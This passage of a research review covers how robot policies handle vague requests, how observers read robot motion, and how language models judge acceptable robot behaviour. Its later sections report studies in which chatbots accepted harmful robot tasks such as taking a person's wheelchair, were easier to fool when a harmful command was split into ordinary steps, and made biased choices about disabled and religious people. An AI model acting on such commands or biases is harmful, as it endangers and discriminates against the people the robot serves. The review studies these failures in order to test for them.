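- Content. A person can state an action ("put the banana in the bowl"), a result ("the banana should be in the bowl") or a purpose ("I need room on this table").
- Reference. A person can name an object or place directly, describe it in a way that depends on the scene ("the yellow fruit"), or leave it out.
- Composition. A person can list every event, group several under one verb ("put the banana and the apple in the bowl"), or describe the whole set at once ("put all the fruit in the bowl").

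To measure how much a request leaves open, Xu and Wu give each action, object and destination a score $\sigma$. The score is 2 if the request states it directly, 1 if the listener has to work it out from the scene, and 0 if the request omits it. A task with $K$ events has $3K$ of these components. The measures are

$$\eta = \frac{1}{3K}\sum_{k,s} \mathbb{1}[\sigma_{k,s} \geq 1], \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{3K}\sum_{k,s} \mathbb{1}[\sigma_{k,s} = 2], \qquad \delta = \frac{J}{K},$$

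where $k$ indexes the events, $s$ indexes the three components of each event, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Semantic coverage, $\eta$, is the share of components that the request expresses at all. Groundedness, $\gamma$, is the share it states directly. Decomposition, $\delta$, compares the number of separate manipulations in the request, $J$, with the number of events.

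Suppose the banana and the apple belong in the bowl, and someone says "Put the fruit away." The request states the action directly for both events. "The fruit" covers both objects, but the listener has to look at the table to see which ones it means. The request omits the bowl, which is the destination in both events. Coverage is therefore $4/6 \approx 0.67$, groundedness is $2/6 \approx 0.33$, and decomposition is $1/2 = 0.5$. "Put the banana in the bowl, then put the apple in the bowl" scores 1 on all three.

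### People say less as tasks grow

Fifty college students who had never operated a robot each watched simulated demonstrations of 15 tasks and made one request per task, for a total of 750. Xu and Wu asked the students to address their requests to another person because people may be unnaturally literal with a robot.

Requests averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one event and 15.8 words for tasks with three or more. Between these two groups, coverage fell from 0.95 to 0.74, groundedness from 0.89 to 0.27, and decomposition from 1.00 to 0.21. A single phrase covering five objects would have a decomposition score of about 0.21.

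How much people left out also depended on the task. When the steps had little in common or had to happen in a certain order, 63% of requests listed them one by one. When the task had an obvious purpose, such as cleaning up toys, only 9% listed the steps, and 55% stated the purpose instead of the actions or the result.

Brief requests work well between people. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, relate this brevity to the maxim of quantity, the convention that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone asked to bring milk will look in the refrigerator without being told, and will keep quiet if they pass a sleeping baby. A robot needs some other source to learn where milk is kept and that it should be quiet near a sleeping baby.

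People at home may leave even more out of their requests than the students did. The students had just watched where every object went, but someone who wants to work at the table may not have thought about where the mug should go.

### The information gap

The policies attempted 120 simulated tabletop tasks from a benchmark introduced in *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026). Two of the policies, π0.5 and π0-FAST, are VLAs. The third, Cosmos3-Edge, is a world-action model, which predicts both the robot's movements and video of what will happen next. Developers had fine-tuned all three on the same collection of real robot recordings.

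A language model, not the students, wrote the requests given to the policies, using chosen combinations of content, reference and composition. When 20 other people saw one of these requests and one written by a student, they identified the student's 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

The information gap is the success rate with a fully specified command minus the success rate with a less complete request. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

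| Request | π0.5 | π0-FAST | Cosmos3-Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 120 tasks: success with full command** | 38.0% | 22.0% | 33.0% |
| Objects and places described through the scene | −2.8 | −3.1 | −2.0 |
| Result instead of action | −4.5 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| Objects and places left out | −11.1 | −7.9 | −9.9 |
| Purpose instead of action | −15.2 | −10.6 | −13.5 |
| **Tasks with several events: success with full command** | 23.5% | 8.2% | 20.1% |
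| Events grouped under one verb | −7.6 | −5.0 | −7.0 |
| Events described as a set | −10.4 | −6.2 | −9.5 |

Stating only a purpose reduced success by the most points. But the policies already succeeded less often on tasks with several events, so describing the events as a set reduced success by a similar proportion. For π0.5, it eliminated 44% of successes on those tasks, while stating only a purpose eliminated 40% across all tasks. For π0-FAST, describing the events as a set eliminated about three quarters of successes on those tasks.

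Success fell further when requests combined these omissions. When a request stated a purpose and treated the objects as a set, as many students' requests for clearing-up tasks did, π0.5 succeeded only 2.9% to 4.3% of the time, depending on how the request referred to the objects.

The scoring may account for some of the drop in success when requests state a purpose. The simulator checks for the benchmark's intended arrangement, so a policy that put the mug on a shelf would fail, even though a person who needs room to work might be just as happy with it there.

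Xu and Wu conclude that the policies are fairly good at working out references from the scene. The small losses are weaker evidence for this than they seem. One of the study's examples contrasts "the left bin" with "the bin on the left", which are nearly identical. As on LIBERO, a policy might also infer the task from the scene, in which case a new description would barely lower its success rate. π0.5 still succeeded 18.8% of the time, about half its best rate, when requests gave a purpose for each event but did not directly state or describe any of the required actions, objects or destinations. The stated purposes may have helped, but the policy probably also relied on the scene.

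Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this more directly by asking for a visible object other than the one that normally went with the scene. All the policies they evaluated still mostly picked up the usual object. Yet simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activity could accurately identify the object named in the instruction. The information was present in the networks but rarely determined where the arm went. This suggests that at least some failures to follow instructions arise in the step from language to movement, and better wording alone may not fix those.

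### The execution gap

Even when the command spelled out every action, object and destination, π0.5 failed more than three quarters of the tasks with several events. Xu and Wu use the term "execution gap" for the part of this failure that depends on how the robot receives and starts each command.

All three policies improved when they received the same commands one at a time, with π0-FAST's success rate rising from 8.2% to 19.5%. This is likely because the training recordings mostly came with short commands for a single event.

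The researchers then had the arm open its gripper and return to its home position before each new command, leaving the objects where they were. This added another 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge. After the arm puts down a banana, it may be in a position where few movements in the policy's training data start, while the home position is a more common starting point. Xu and Wu suggest that Cosmos3-Edge depends less on returning home because it also predicts video, but they did not test this.

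The gains from separate commands may be harder to achieve in a home. The simulator signalled to the system when each event was complete, or moved on when its time ran out. A real robot would have to detect for itself that the banana was in the bowl.

### Putting a language model in front of the policy

One remedy is to have a language model rewrite the request before the policy receives it. The model could look at the table, turn "clear the table" into a list of objects and destinations, and describe each event in words the policy can process. That could close much of the information gap. But even if the rewritten commands were as good as Xu and Wu's full ones, π0.5 would still complete only about 38% of the tasks. A planner that also issued the commands one at a time could close part of the execution gap, but the arm would still drop things and miss grasps.

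The language model would also have to guess what the user wanted. The command "Put the white mug in the bin" suits the policy well, but it is wrong if the user wanted the mug in the dishwasher. Stored preferences, like the notes that ICLHF keeps, could help the model choose the destination. They would help less with how the robot moves, since Park and colleagues found that policies often ignore instructions about movement even when the user states them.

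Unlike Xu and Wu, Watts and Cui (2026) tested a rewriter in *Rephrase Before You Act*. They had found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate of π0, an earlier VLA, by 44 percentage points. They tested many phrasings on π0 and had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". Another model then used the rules to rewrite each new request once, before the robot moved.

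They tested this on 12 new simulated tasks with 363 phrases from a survey. π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time with the original phrases and about 28% with Claude's rewrites. With the benchmark's standard instructions, one per task, it succeeded 36.1% of the time, so rewriting recovered less than half of the difference. Claude's rewrites worked less well without the rules, so a language model that writes clear English does not automatically write English that suits a particular robot.

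A rewriter can also learn from the robot's successes and failures. *VLA Grounder* (Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to turn requests into descriptions of what the robot could see, such as "the tall white glass" for a champagne glass. On simulated tasks in which a robot had to put an object on the board showing the right symbol, the average success rate rose from 18.3% to 40.0% for π0 and from 24.4% to 63.9% for OpenVLA, another VLA. Rewriting should help most on tasks like these, which required much the same movement each time but made the target hard to identify. Gains were smaller on tasks with several objects, where the robot made more execution errors.

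### When the planner also manages the steps

Splitting longer tasks into steps has worked less well. In *PAIR*, Pyo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 40 simulated household tasks, such as washing a shirt, from requests that people had written for an imagined robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 and another VLA on 340 demonstrations and added a small language-model planner to split up the tasks. Without the planner, π0.5 completed 14.7% of the steps. With it, π0.5 completed 14.0%, and neither VLA finished any task.

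Bad timing was one cause. More than 80% of the instructions that the planner replaced had lasted only five seconds, but the VLAs typically needed 22 to 24 seconds to pick something up. Correct plans hardly helped, because the robots kept failing at physical steps. The small number of demonstrations probably contributed to the VLAs' low scores. Even when software carried out every physical step perfectly, the best planner completed an average of only 57.3% of the plan before its first missed step.

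Training the planner and the policy together may work better than training them separately and then combining them. *CoT-WAM* (2026) reports success rates of 20.4% and 25.4% on two sets of long simulated tasks with joint training. A separately trained planner and policy succeeded less than 1% of the time on both sets. When software with perfect information chose the steps, the same separately trained policy reached only 5.6% and 2.7%.

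Developers can also train the policy on more varied requests, but the benefit may shrink as the number of tasks grows. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) raised π0.5's success rate on new instructions in familiar scenes from 0% to 90% when they trained it on one task, but only from 0% to 28% when they trained it on many.

### Letting a general model control the arm

The most successful approach so far uses general-purpose AI models instead of a VLA. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave these models camera images and let them write and run code that moved the arm, checking the result as they went. With Gemini 4 Argon, this system completed 85.6% of attempts at the same 120 RoboLab tasks with the standard instructions and 84.0% with vaguer ones. For π0.5, vaguer wording reduced success from 28.0% to 15.2%. These results show that robots can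 handle loosely worded requests, even though many current VLAs struggle with them.

Using Claude Opus 5.5, the system also succeeded in 104 of 108 trials on real robot arms, but it was slow. Successful trials took an average of 280 seconds, including 211 seconds of reasoning by the model. RoboLab's vague instructions are less demanding than some of Xu and Wu's, because they mostly leave out names and details instead of giving only a purpose.

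The trials measured task success, but people might not want their dishes handled in some of the ways the robot used. For example, the robot was asked to put a bowl on a plate, and the bowl was too wide to grip. The robot slid the plate against the bin the bowl was resting on, then pushed the bowl over the edge so that it fell onto the plate.

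## Predicting what an observer expects a robot to do

Someone watching the robot slide a plate against a bin would probably not have guessed that it was about to push a bowl onto the plate. Whether that person would have minded is a separate question about their preferences, since people can welcome a result they didn't expect.

Some surprises come from facts about the robot that the observer doesn't know. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of Fetch, a robot that picks up and carries objects. Its design requires it to tuck its arms and crouch before it moves. A newcomer who has asked it to carry a block across the room may not understand why it crouches.

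### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Researchers used to apply several overlapping terms to behaviour that observers can make sense of. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, separated three properties:

- Explicable behaviour is close to what the observer expects, given a known goal. Fetch's crouch is inexplicable to someone who knows where the block has to go but not that the robot has to crouch.
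- Legible behaviour reveals the goal. If the block could go to a table on the left or a table on the right, a step to the left shows which one the robot is heading for.
- Predictable behaviour reveals the rest of the plan, given the goal. If two corridors lead to the same table, a step into one of them shows which way the robot will go.

A plan can have one of these properties without the others. If the two corridors are equally short, either route is explicable, but an observer can't predict which one the robot will take until it sets off. A robot that enters a much longer corridor with no side doors is predictable from then on, even if the observer doesn't understand why it went that way.

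Older papers use the words differently. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) called a movement predictable if it matched what an observer who knew the goal would expect. Chakraborti and colleagues call this explicable. The experiments in the 2013 paper supported the idea that matching expectations and revealing the goal can conflict.

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses the example of a robot hand reaching for a green object next to a red one to show that moving as people expect can conflict with making the goal clear. Observers expect the hand to go straight to its target, but at first a straight path could lead to either object. A path that bends away from the red object reveals the goal sooner but is less expected.

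They assume that observers expect efficient movements. Each path has a cost $C$, such as its length, and its score for matching expectations is $e^{-C}$. To guess the goal, the observer asks how much of a detour the movement so far would be for each object. If both objects are equally likely targets and the observer considers only the shortest way to finish, the probability of green is

$$P(\text{green}) = \sigma(d_{\text{red}} - d_{\text{green}}),$$

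where $d$ is the extra distance for each object and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose the green and red objects are both 10 units away and the hand has moved 3 units. On the straight path, it has 7 units left to green and 7.7 to red, so the detours are 0 and 0.7, and the observer gives green a probability of 0.67. On a bent path, it might have 7.5 units left to green and 9.1 to red. The detours are then 0.5 and 2.1, and the probability rises to 0.83. But if the hand now goes straight to green, its whole path is 10.5 units long instead of 10, which multiplies its score for matching expectations by $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$.

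Dragan and Srinivasa limited how much the robot could exaggerate its movements, because they found that straying too far from the expected path confused people and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. Within such limits, legible movement seems to have other benefits. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier studies in which it improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety.

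For an arm reaching across a table, it is reasonable to assume that observers expect a short path. Their expectations for household tasks are harder to model, because people can have very different ideas about how to do them. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd's feedback would be much use with one particular person.

Fetch has to crouch before it can move, so it can't match the observer's expectations by moving differently. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how a robot can instead change those expectations with an explanation. Saying "I have to crouch before I can move" would probably be enough for the observer to expect the crouch next time. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) treats explicable behaviour and explanations as two ways to help the observer understand what the robot intends. It also notes that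 a robot generally cannot know which model of it the observer is using, so it may not know when to explain.

### When the user and the robot have different models of the world

Wrong beliefs about a robot also affect the instructions people give it. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) consider a user who chooses a reward to produce the behaviour they want. The user predicts the robot's behaviour from their own model of the world, while the robot acts on its own model.

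Each of the user's expectations has the form $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k \rangle$, where $S_e$ is a set of states, $\mathcal{O}$ is a relation such as "equals" or "is more than", and $k$ is a number from 0 to 1. An expectation constrains how often the robot visits those states, with later visits counting for less. A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the user thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the user's model. It is misspecified if at least one of the best policies in the robot's model violates an expectation.

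As an invented example, suppose a user wants the robot to reach a room without crossing the carpet. The expectation set is $\langle \{\text{room}\}, >, 0 \rangle$ and $\langle \{\text{carpet}\}, =, 0 \rangle$. The user knows of a two-step route across the carpet and a five-step route through the hall. They give the robot 10 points for reaching the room and deduct 1 point per step and 5 points for crossing the carpet. In the user's model, the hall route scores $10 - 5 = 5$ and the carpet route scores $10 - 2 - 5 = 3$, so the robot should use the hall.

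But a delivery is blocking the hall, and the user doesn't know. The robot can cross the carpet for 3 points or stay where it is for 0, so it crosses. If the user had deducted 20 points for the carpet, crossing it would score −12 and the robot would stay where it is. Both rewards are human-sufficient but misspecified. No other reward would help, because the robot cannot reach the room without crossing the carpet.

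Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that in some cases, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The carpet example is such a case, but an unsurprising one, since no behaviour could meet both expectations. Their proof uses a case in which the robot could do what the user wants. One switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed them up, so any reward that looks right to the user favours the unsafe switch.

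This proof depends on what the user can reward. The paper defines rewards for actions that the robot takes in a state, and the robot can't act after reaching an end state, so the user can only reward pressing a switch. If the user could reward reaching the safe state, a robot that knew what the switches did would press the right one, whatever the user believed they did. So the switch example is partly an argument for telling a robot which result to achieve. The carpet example doesn't depend on this detail, because in it the user rewards the result.

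### Asking about the difference

Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot use the reward to work out what the user might expect, and ask the user when it can't meet all of those expectations. Suppose the carpet example had a third route, which takes eight steps through the kitchen and scores 2. A robot that follows the original reward would still cross the carpet for 3 points, even though the kitchen route would meet both expectations.

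The proposed method begins with the best plans in the user's model, which here go through the hall. The user may want the robot to avoid any place that none of these plans visits, such as the carpet or the kitchen. They may also want it to visit every place that all of these plans visit, such as the hall and the room. The robot then looks for a policy in its own model that meets all of these expectations. None exists because the hall is blocked, so the robot asks about the places that cause the conflict. It might ask whether it has to go through the hall and whether it has to avoid the kitchen. If the user says no to both, it takes the kitchen route. If the kitchen is also off limits, the robot learns that it can't meet the user's expectations, and it could then report that the hall is blocked.

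The researchers tested the method on five types of simulated grid, with sides of 3 to 12 squares. On the largest grid of each type, the method asked an average of 2.4 to 14.3 questions and took between 35 seconds and four minutes. Another method that asks questions did not solve any of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which tries to infer the reward the user intended, took less than a second but asked no questions. On the same grids, it violated an average of 1 to 6 expectations.

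The new method violated none, but the researchers had guaranteed this by giving the robot an accurate copy of the user's model and having software answer every question correctly. In a home, the robot would not know that the user was unaware of the delivery in the hall. Real users would also make mistakes, and few would put up with 14 questions before the robot crossed a room.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the first assumption by giving the robot a set of models the user might have. Its example is a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre. The tourist may want to see both places but doesn't mention them, because every route they can imagine includes them. For each possible user model, the robot therefore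 looks for places that every successful route must pass through. It then asks about those it can't fit into its own plan.

It chooses its questions to keep the expected number low. Suppose it can include either a bridge or a square, but not both. It estimates a 90% chance that the tourist wants to see the bridge and a 20% chance for the square. If it asks about the bridge first, it will need a second question 90% of the time, for an average of 1.9 questions. If it asks about the square first, the average is 1.2, because it can choose the bridge without asking anything else when the tourist says no.

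*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) focuses on the assumptions behind a single instruction. It defines a mismatch as a condition that the person assumes is true but the robot cannot confirm, such as the hall being clear. The robot still needs an estimate of what the person assumes, and a language model might be able to provide one.

### Using a language model to predict the observer's view

Before acting, a robot could describe its plan to a language model and ask whether a person watching would find the plan explicable. Answering requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. The model needs a second level of this ability, because it has to judge what a person would think about the robot's intentions.

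Verma and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on this in late 2023. They wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five domains and four types of behaviour. The domains were Fetch, a grid with blocked passages, a grid whose layout could change, a search-and-rescue mission and a shipping port. The types of behaviour were explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscatory (hiding the robot's goal). For each situation, the models decided whether the behaviour (or, for the changeable grid, the layout) fitted the description, and then chose a reason.

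The researchers also gave the situations to 100 people, 20 for each domain. People gave the expected answer to the first question 69% to 74% of the time, depending on the domain. The rate varied more by type of behaviour. Averaged over the five domains, it was 83% for predictability, 80% for legibility and 75% for obfuscation, but only 44% for explicability, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

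Fetch had the lowest score. Only 30% of participants called its tuck and crouch inexplicable, although they had read in the question that actions which seem unnecessary make behaviour inexplicable. Perhaps the others assumed that the robot had a reason. A language model that gave the "correct" answer, "inexplicable", would have been wrong about most of the people it was supposed to represent.

GPT-4 did well at first, scoring much better than chance. Participants mostly agreed with its explanations, giving them average ratings of 3.47 out of 5 for explicability and 4.0 to 4.23 for the other types. The distribution of GPT-4's answers was closer to the participants' than to the answer key's, which is encouraging for a model that is supposed to predict people. On a statistical measure that is zero when two distributions match, GPT-4 differed from the participants by 0.04 and from the answer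 key by 0.30. However, the measure compares overall distributions, so it could miss disagreements about individual situations.

The researchers then changed the text in ways that should not have confused a careful reader:

- They added irrelevant information. In the Fetch example, the robot wore a label saying that it was not legible, but the observer couldn't read the label. GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four types of behaviour.
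- They added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, and offered "can't say" as an answer. This was now the correct answer in every situation, but GPT-4 got 19 of the 20 wrong.

They also asked GPT-4 the same questions 10 times, and its answers switched between yes and no. This is weaker evidence, because the main version of the test used the highest randomness setting.

To test how people would handle the changes, the researchers showed 20 new participants a video of a real Fetch robot picking up a block and stepping left. 90% said the movement was legible in the ordinary video, and 85% said so when the robot had an unreadable label on it. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% chose "can't say" and the rest said no. The test covered only one of the 20 situations, so it doesn't show how people would handle the others.

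The researchers also gave frames from the videos to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They tried four selections of frames from the blurred video. With three of them, the model answered that it could not clearly see the robot acting, but still called the movement legible. A robot that relied on such answers might conclude that people knew where it was going even when they could not see it.

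These results describe models from 2023. No one appears to have published a repetition with models from 2025 or 2026, so whether current models can predict an observer's view of a robot in these situations is untested. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) still cites Verma and colleagues for the claim that language models are not reliable at this.

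Newer research on related abilities is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that language models match people on fixed theory-of-mind tests, but that the link between how they represent beliefs and how they plan actions is brittle. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared people with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, in a persuasion game. o3 did better than people when it was told the other player's state of mind, but worse when that information was hidden. A robot usually lacks this information, because observers rarely say what they expect.

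*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, could estimate from transcripts how 25 older adults had answered a questionnaire about talking to a robot. The models' estimates of enjoyment were fairly good, correlating with people's answers at 0.46 to 0.72. Their estimates of how strange the conversation felt were negatively correlated with the answers, from −0.44 to −0.67. Seven people had found the conversation both enjoyable and strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable.

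In a live trial with four lab members, two discussed consciousness with the robot and gave the conversation the highest possible score for strangeness, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it the lowest. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that the models missed the strangeness because people often don't express it. The study concerned conversations, not movements, but someone puzzled by Fetch's crouch might also keep quiet about it.

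Developers can predict observers' judgments of a robot without using a language model. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) uses a network of cause-and-effect relationships to predict how people will judge a moving robot's competence and intentions. The paper also uses the network to find alternative movements, which raised perceived competence by 83% in cases where the robot had seemed incompetent.

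*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) objects to a more basic assumption, that one party interprets the other's behaviour by drawing conclusions from the outside. It argues that people and robots establish the meaning of behaviour together, by interacting. For example, Fetch might pause when someone looks puzzled and answer their question, without needing to predict their reaction.

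## Deciding which robot behaviour is acceptable

A robot that could predict every observer's reaction would still have to decide what to do, because people want different things from it, and some want things it should refuse to do.

People disagree more often about what a companion robot should do than about what a robot arm should do, because companion robots do much of their work without instructions. If someone is upset but busy working, the robot could reasonably offer comfort or stay quietly nearby. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected people's views on 210 such situations in the home. The paper lists 18 behaviours, such as comforting someone, exploring the room and returning to the charging dock. Each scenario offered only the behaviours that were possible in it, about ten on average.

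One hundred people judged about 40 scenarios each. They could mark each behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate, or leave it unmarked, and they chose the one they most wanted from the robot.

### Preferred, appropriate and inappropriate

In one scenario, the robot's battery is low, and in about 25 minutes it has to start a task that involves moving around. Of the 17 people who judged this scenario, 14 thought charging was appropriate and 12 thought quietly keeping the user company was. But when they had to choose, 11 of the 16 who gave a valid first choice picked charging and only one picked quiet company.

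The two behaviours would have looked almost equally good if people had only marked what was appropriate. If they had only given their first choice, quiet company would have looked about as bad as something everyone objected to. The "inappropriate" label adds information too, because two people applied it to charging, the most popular behaviour.

Xu and colleagues therefore score a prediction in two ways. Let $\hat{b}_q$ be the behaviour that a robot would choose in scenario $q$, $y_{uq}$ the first choice of person $u$, and $R_{uq}$ the set of behaviours that this person marked as inappropriate. Over all valid answers $\mathcal{D}$,

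$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(u,q) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}[\hat{b}_q = y_{uq}], \qquad \text{reject} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(u,q) \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}[\hat{b}_q \in R_{uq}].$$

In the low-battery scenario, a robot that went to charge would match 11 of 16 first choices, or 69%. A robot that kept the user company would match only 6% of them, but most people would still find its behaviour acceptable.

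### How well language models guessed

Seven language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, answered every scenario 16 times, playing a different personality each time. The researchers treated these answers as votes and predicted that people would want the answer with the most votes.

| How the behaviour was chosen | Matched the person's first choice | Was one the person had marked inappropriate |
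|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.3% | 37.3% |
| Most popular behaviour in other scenarios | 15.4% | 44.7% |
| Votes of GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 11.7% |
| Votes of all seven models | 39.8% | 12.0% |

Always choosing the most popular human answer to each scenario would match 49.1% of first choices. This is the upper limit for any robot that treats everyone alike in a given scenario, because the most popular answers are taken from the same answers used for scoring. GPT-5.6-sol came within about eight points of the limit, which is good. To exceed it, a robot would need to know something about the person as well as the situation.

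There may be less disagreement than this in homes, because Xu and colleagues built 114 of the scenarios around cues that support different kinds of behaviour. For example, a user might have recently turned the robot away but just invited it over.

The models also gave a narrower range of answers than people. After the researchers adjusted for the number of answers, people chose an average of 4.68 different behaviours per scenario, while the models chose 2.06 to 3.46, even though they played 16 personalities. All seven models chose quiet behaviour more often than people did, and six chose social contact less often. A developer who used these models as stand-ins for customers would miss some of real customers' reactions.

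Some of the variety among people may be inconsistency, however. Each participant saw one scenario twice, and only 43 of the 99 whose answers were available chose the same behaviour both times. That 43% is barely higher than the rate at which GPT-5.6-sol matched people's first choices, though the comparison is loose because it rests on one question per person. Xu and colleagues also warn that one repeated question can't separate inattention from a change of mind. In 63 of the 4,000 answers, which they left out of the scores, people named as their favourite a behaviour that they had marked as inappropriate.

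All the authors work for Xdream Robotics, a robot company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. The study also used no robot, only a questionnaire with descriptions in Chinese. Someone who approves of a robot described as one that "stays quietly nearby" may feel differently about a machine standing behind their chair.

### Why earlier results looked better

An earlier comparison seemed to show closer agreement between models and people. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and four other models the questions from three studies with 126 to 239 participants each. In the first study, people had watched 16 videos of robots in awkward situations, such as knocking a box off a table, and rated six possible responses, such as apologising or asking for help. GPT-4's ratings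 had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. The second study asked how desirable, intentional or surprising various behaviours were, and the correlation was 0.83. The third tested whether people judge the same behaviour differently when a robot does it instead of a human, and no model's answers correlated strongly with the participants'.

GPT-4 gave only one rating per question, so its ratings could match typical opinion closely without showing who disagreed. Rank correlation also compares only the order of the ratings, so a model that rated everything two points too high would have a perfect correlation and still approve of behaviour that people dislike. Wachowiak and colleagues found that the models they compared did tend to rate behaviour as more desirable than people did. Reward models trained only on comparisons share this weakness because their scores have no fixed zero.

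Describing the situations in words may also have made the task easier. When the researchers instead gave frames from the videos to a version of GPT-4, it correctly described fewer than half of them, and its ratings were further from people's.

### When the robot knows who someone is

A robot that offers comfort to someone who wanted quiet does little harm. Treating people worse because of who they are, or helping one person hurt another, is far more serious. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested language models for both in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. The researchers were at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published the paper in 2025 with Hundt listed before Azeem. The results below are from the 2024 version.

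In the discrimination tests, a model completed a sentence about what a robot should do. One sentence said the robot could stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away, and ended just before the answer. The researchers changed only the description of the person, for example from "German" to "blind", and compared the probabilities the model gave each option. They tested a 2022 version of GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral 7B.

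GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work. When it had to ask one of two people to carry a heavy box, it nearly always chose the one without a disability, whatever the other's disability was, and it usually did the same for cooking dinner. Mistral's most likely choice of facial expression for meeting someone described as Christian, Muslim or Jewish was disgust. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room if the occupant was described as a "gypsy" but not as "Romani", although the words refer to the same people.

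Not all the differences harmed disadvantaged groups. Both models tended to give white and able-bodied people a low priority for rescue, which Azeem and colleagues consider mostly positive because other groups are often more vulnerable in disasters.

The tests are somewhat artificial. The model had to choose based on a word or two about a person and could not ask that person anything. A careful designer would not let a robot decide whom to trust this way. Azeem and colleagues agree that some of the tasks are wrong in themselves, but they included them because a robot could pick up such details from conversations or its cameras, and the details could end up in the prompt without anyone planning it.

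### Commands a robot should refuse

For the safety tests, the researchers wrote 31 harmful tasks involving theft, spying, intimidation and other abuse. Four chatbots rated each task twice, once only on how feasible it was for a robot and once on both feasibility and acceptability. Four of the tasks were also impossible to do properly, such as identifying criminals by their appearance.

| Number of failures | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Copilot (GPT-4) | Gemini | HuggingChat (Llama 2) |
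|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task rated acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmful task rated feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Impossible task rated feasible | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Azeem and colleagues count a model as unsafe if it makes even one of these mistakes, so all four models failed. They compare this rule to aircraft testing, where one failure of a critical part is enough to ground the aircraft. This standard is sensible for deciding whether to allow a robot into a home, but it hides large differences between the models. Copilot accepted one in 31 of the harmful tasks, while HuggingChat accepted nearly a third.

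The second row of the table is weaker evidence than the first. Azeem and colleagues treat a rating of "feasible" as a form of approval, but a model that rates a theft as feasible may only be assessing correctly what a robot arm can do.

The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, without permission, perhaps because they treated it as tidying up. The chatbots did much better when a command named the offence than when it described the same act as a series of ordinary steps. This is a serious weakness in a robot, because people mostly give robots steps to carry out, and someone with bad intentions has no reason to reveal them.

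Some commands would be ambiguous even to a careful model. One, whose wording suggested blackmail, was to deliver a photograph to someone and collect money for it. Azeem and colleagues point out that similar words might be part of an ordinary sale in an art gallery. Their list of acceptable tasks includes rearranging the keys on someone's keyboard as a practical joke, which could become harassment if the robot did it every day.

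When the prompt asked only whether each task was feasible, the chatbots were wrong about roughly a fifth of all tasks, including harmless ones. Also asking whether the task was acceptable reduced this to an eighth. But the researchers ran each version of the prompt only once per model, so small differences may be due to chance.

The chatbots dated from December 2023, and there seems to be no published rerun of these tests with models from 2025 or 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would accept such a command, but they do show what to test for. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) calls such robots "currently unsafe" for general use, but tests of 2023 models cannot establish that for the models a company would install today. The tests also involved no robots. According to *LLM-powered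 robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior* (Petrova, 2025), the researchers accept that real robots have other components that might prevent harm, but argue that no robot should rely on a language model alone. They want independent safety certification before such robots go into use, as in aviation and medicine.

### Letting each user decide

One answer to disagreement is personalisation, where the robot learns and does what each user wants. The best argument for it is the 49.1% limit in *InterSocialBench*. A robot that ignores who it is serving will get about half of those first choices wrong, however well it models people in general.

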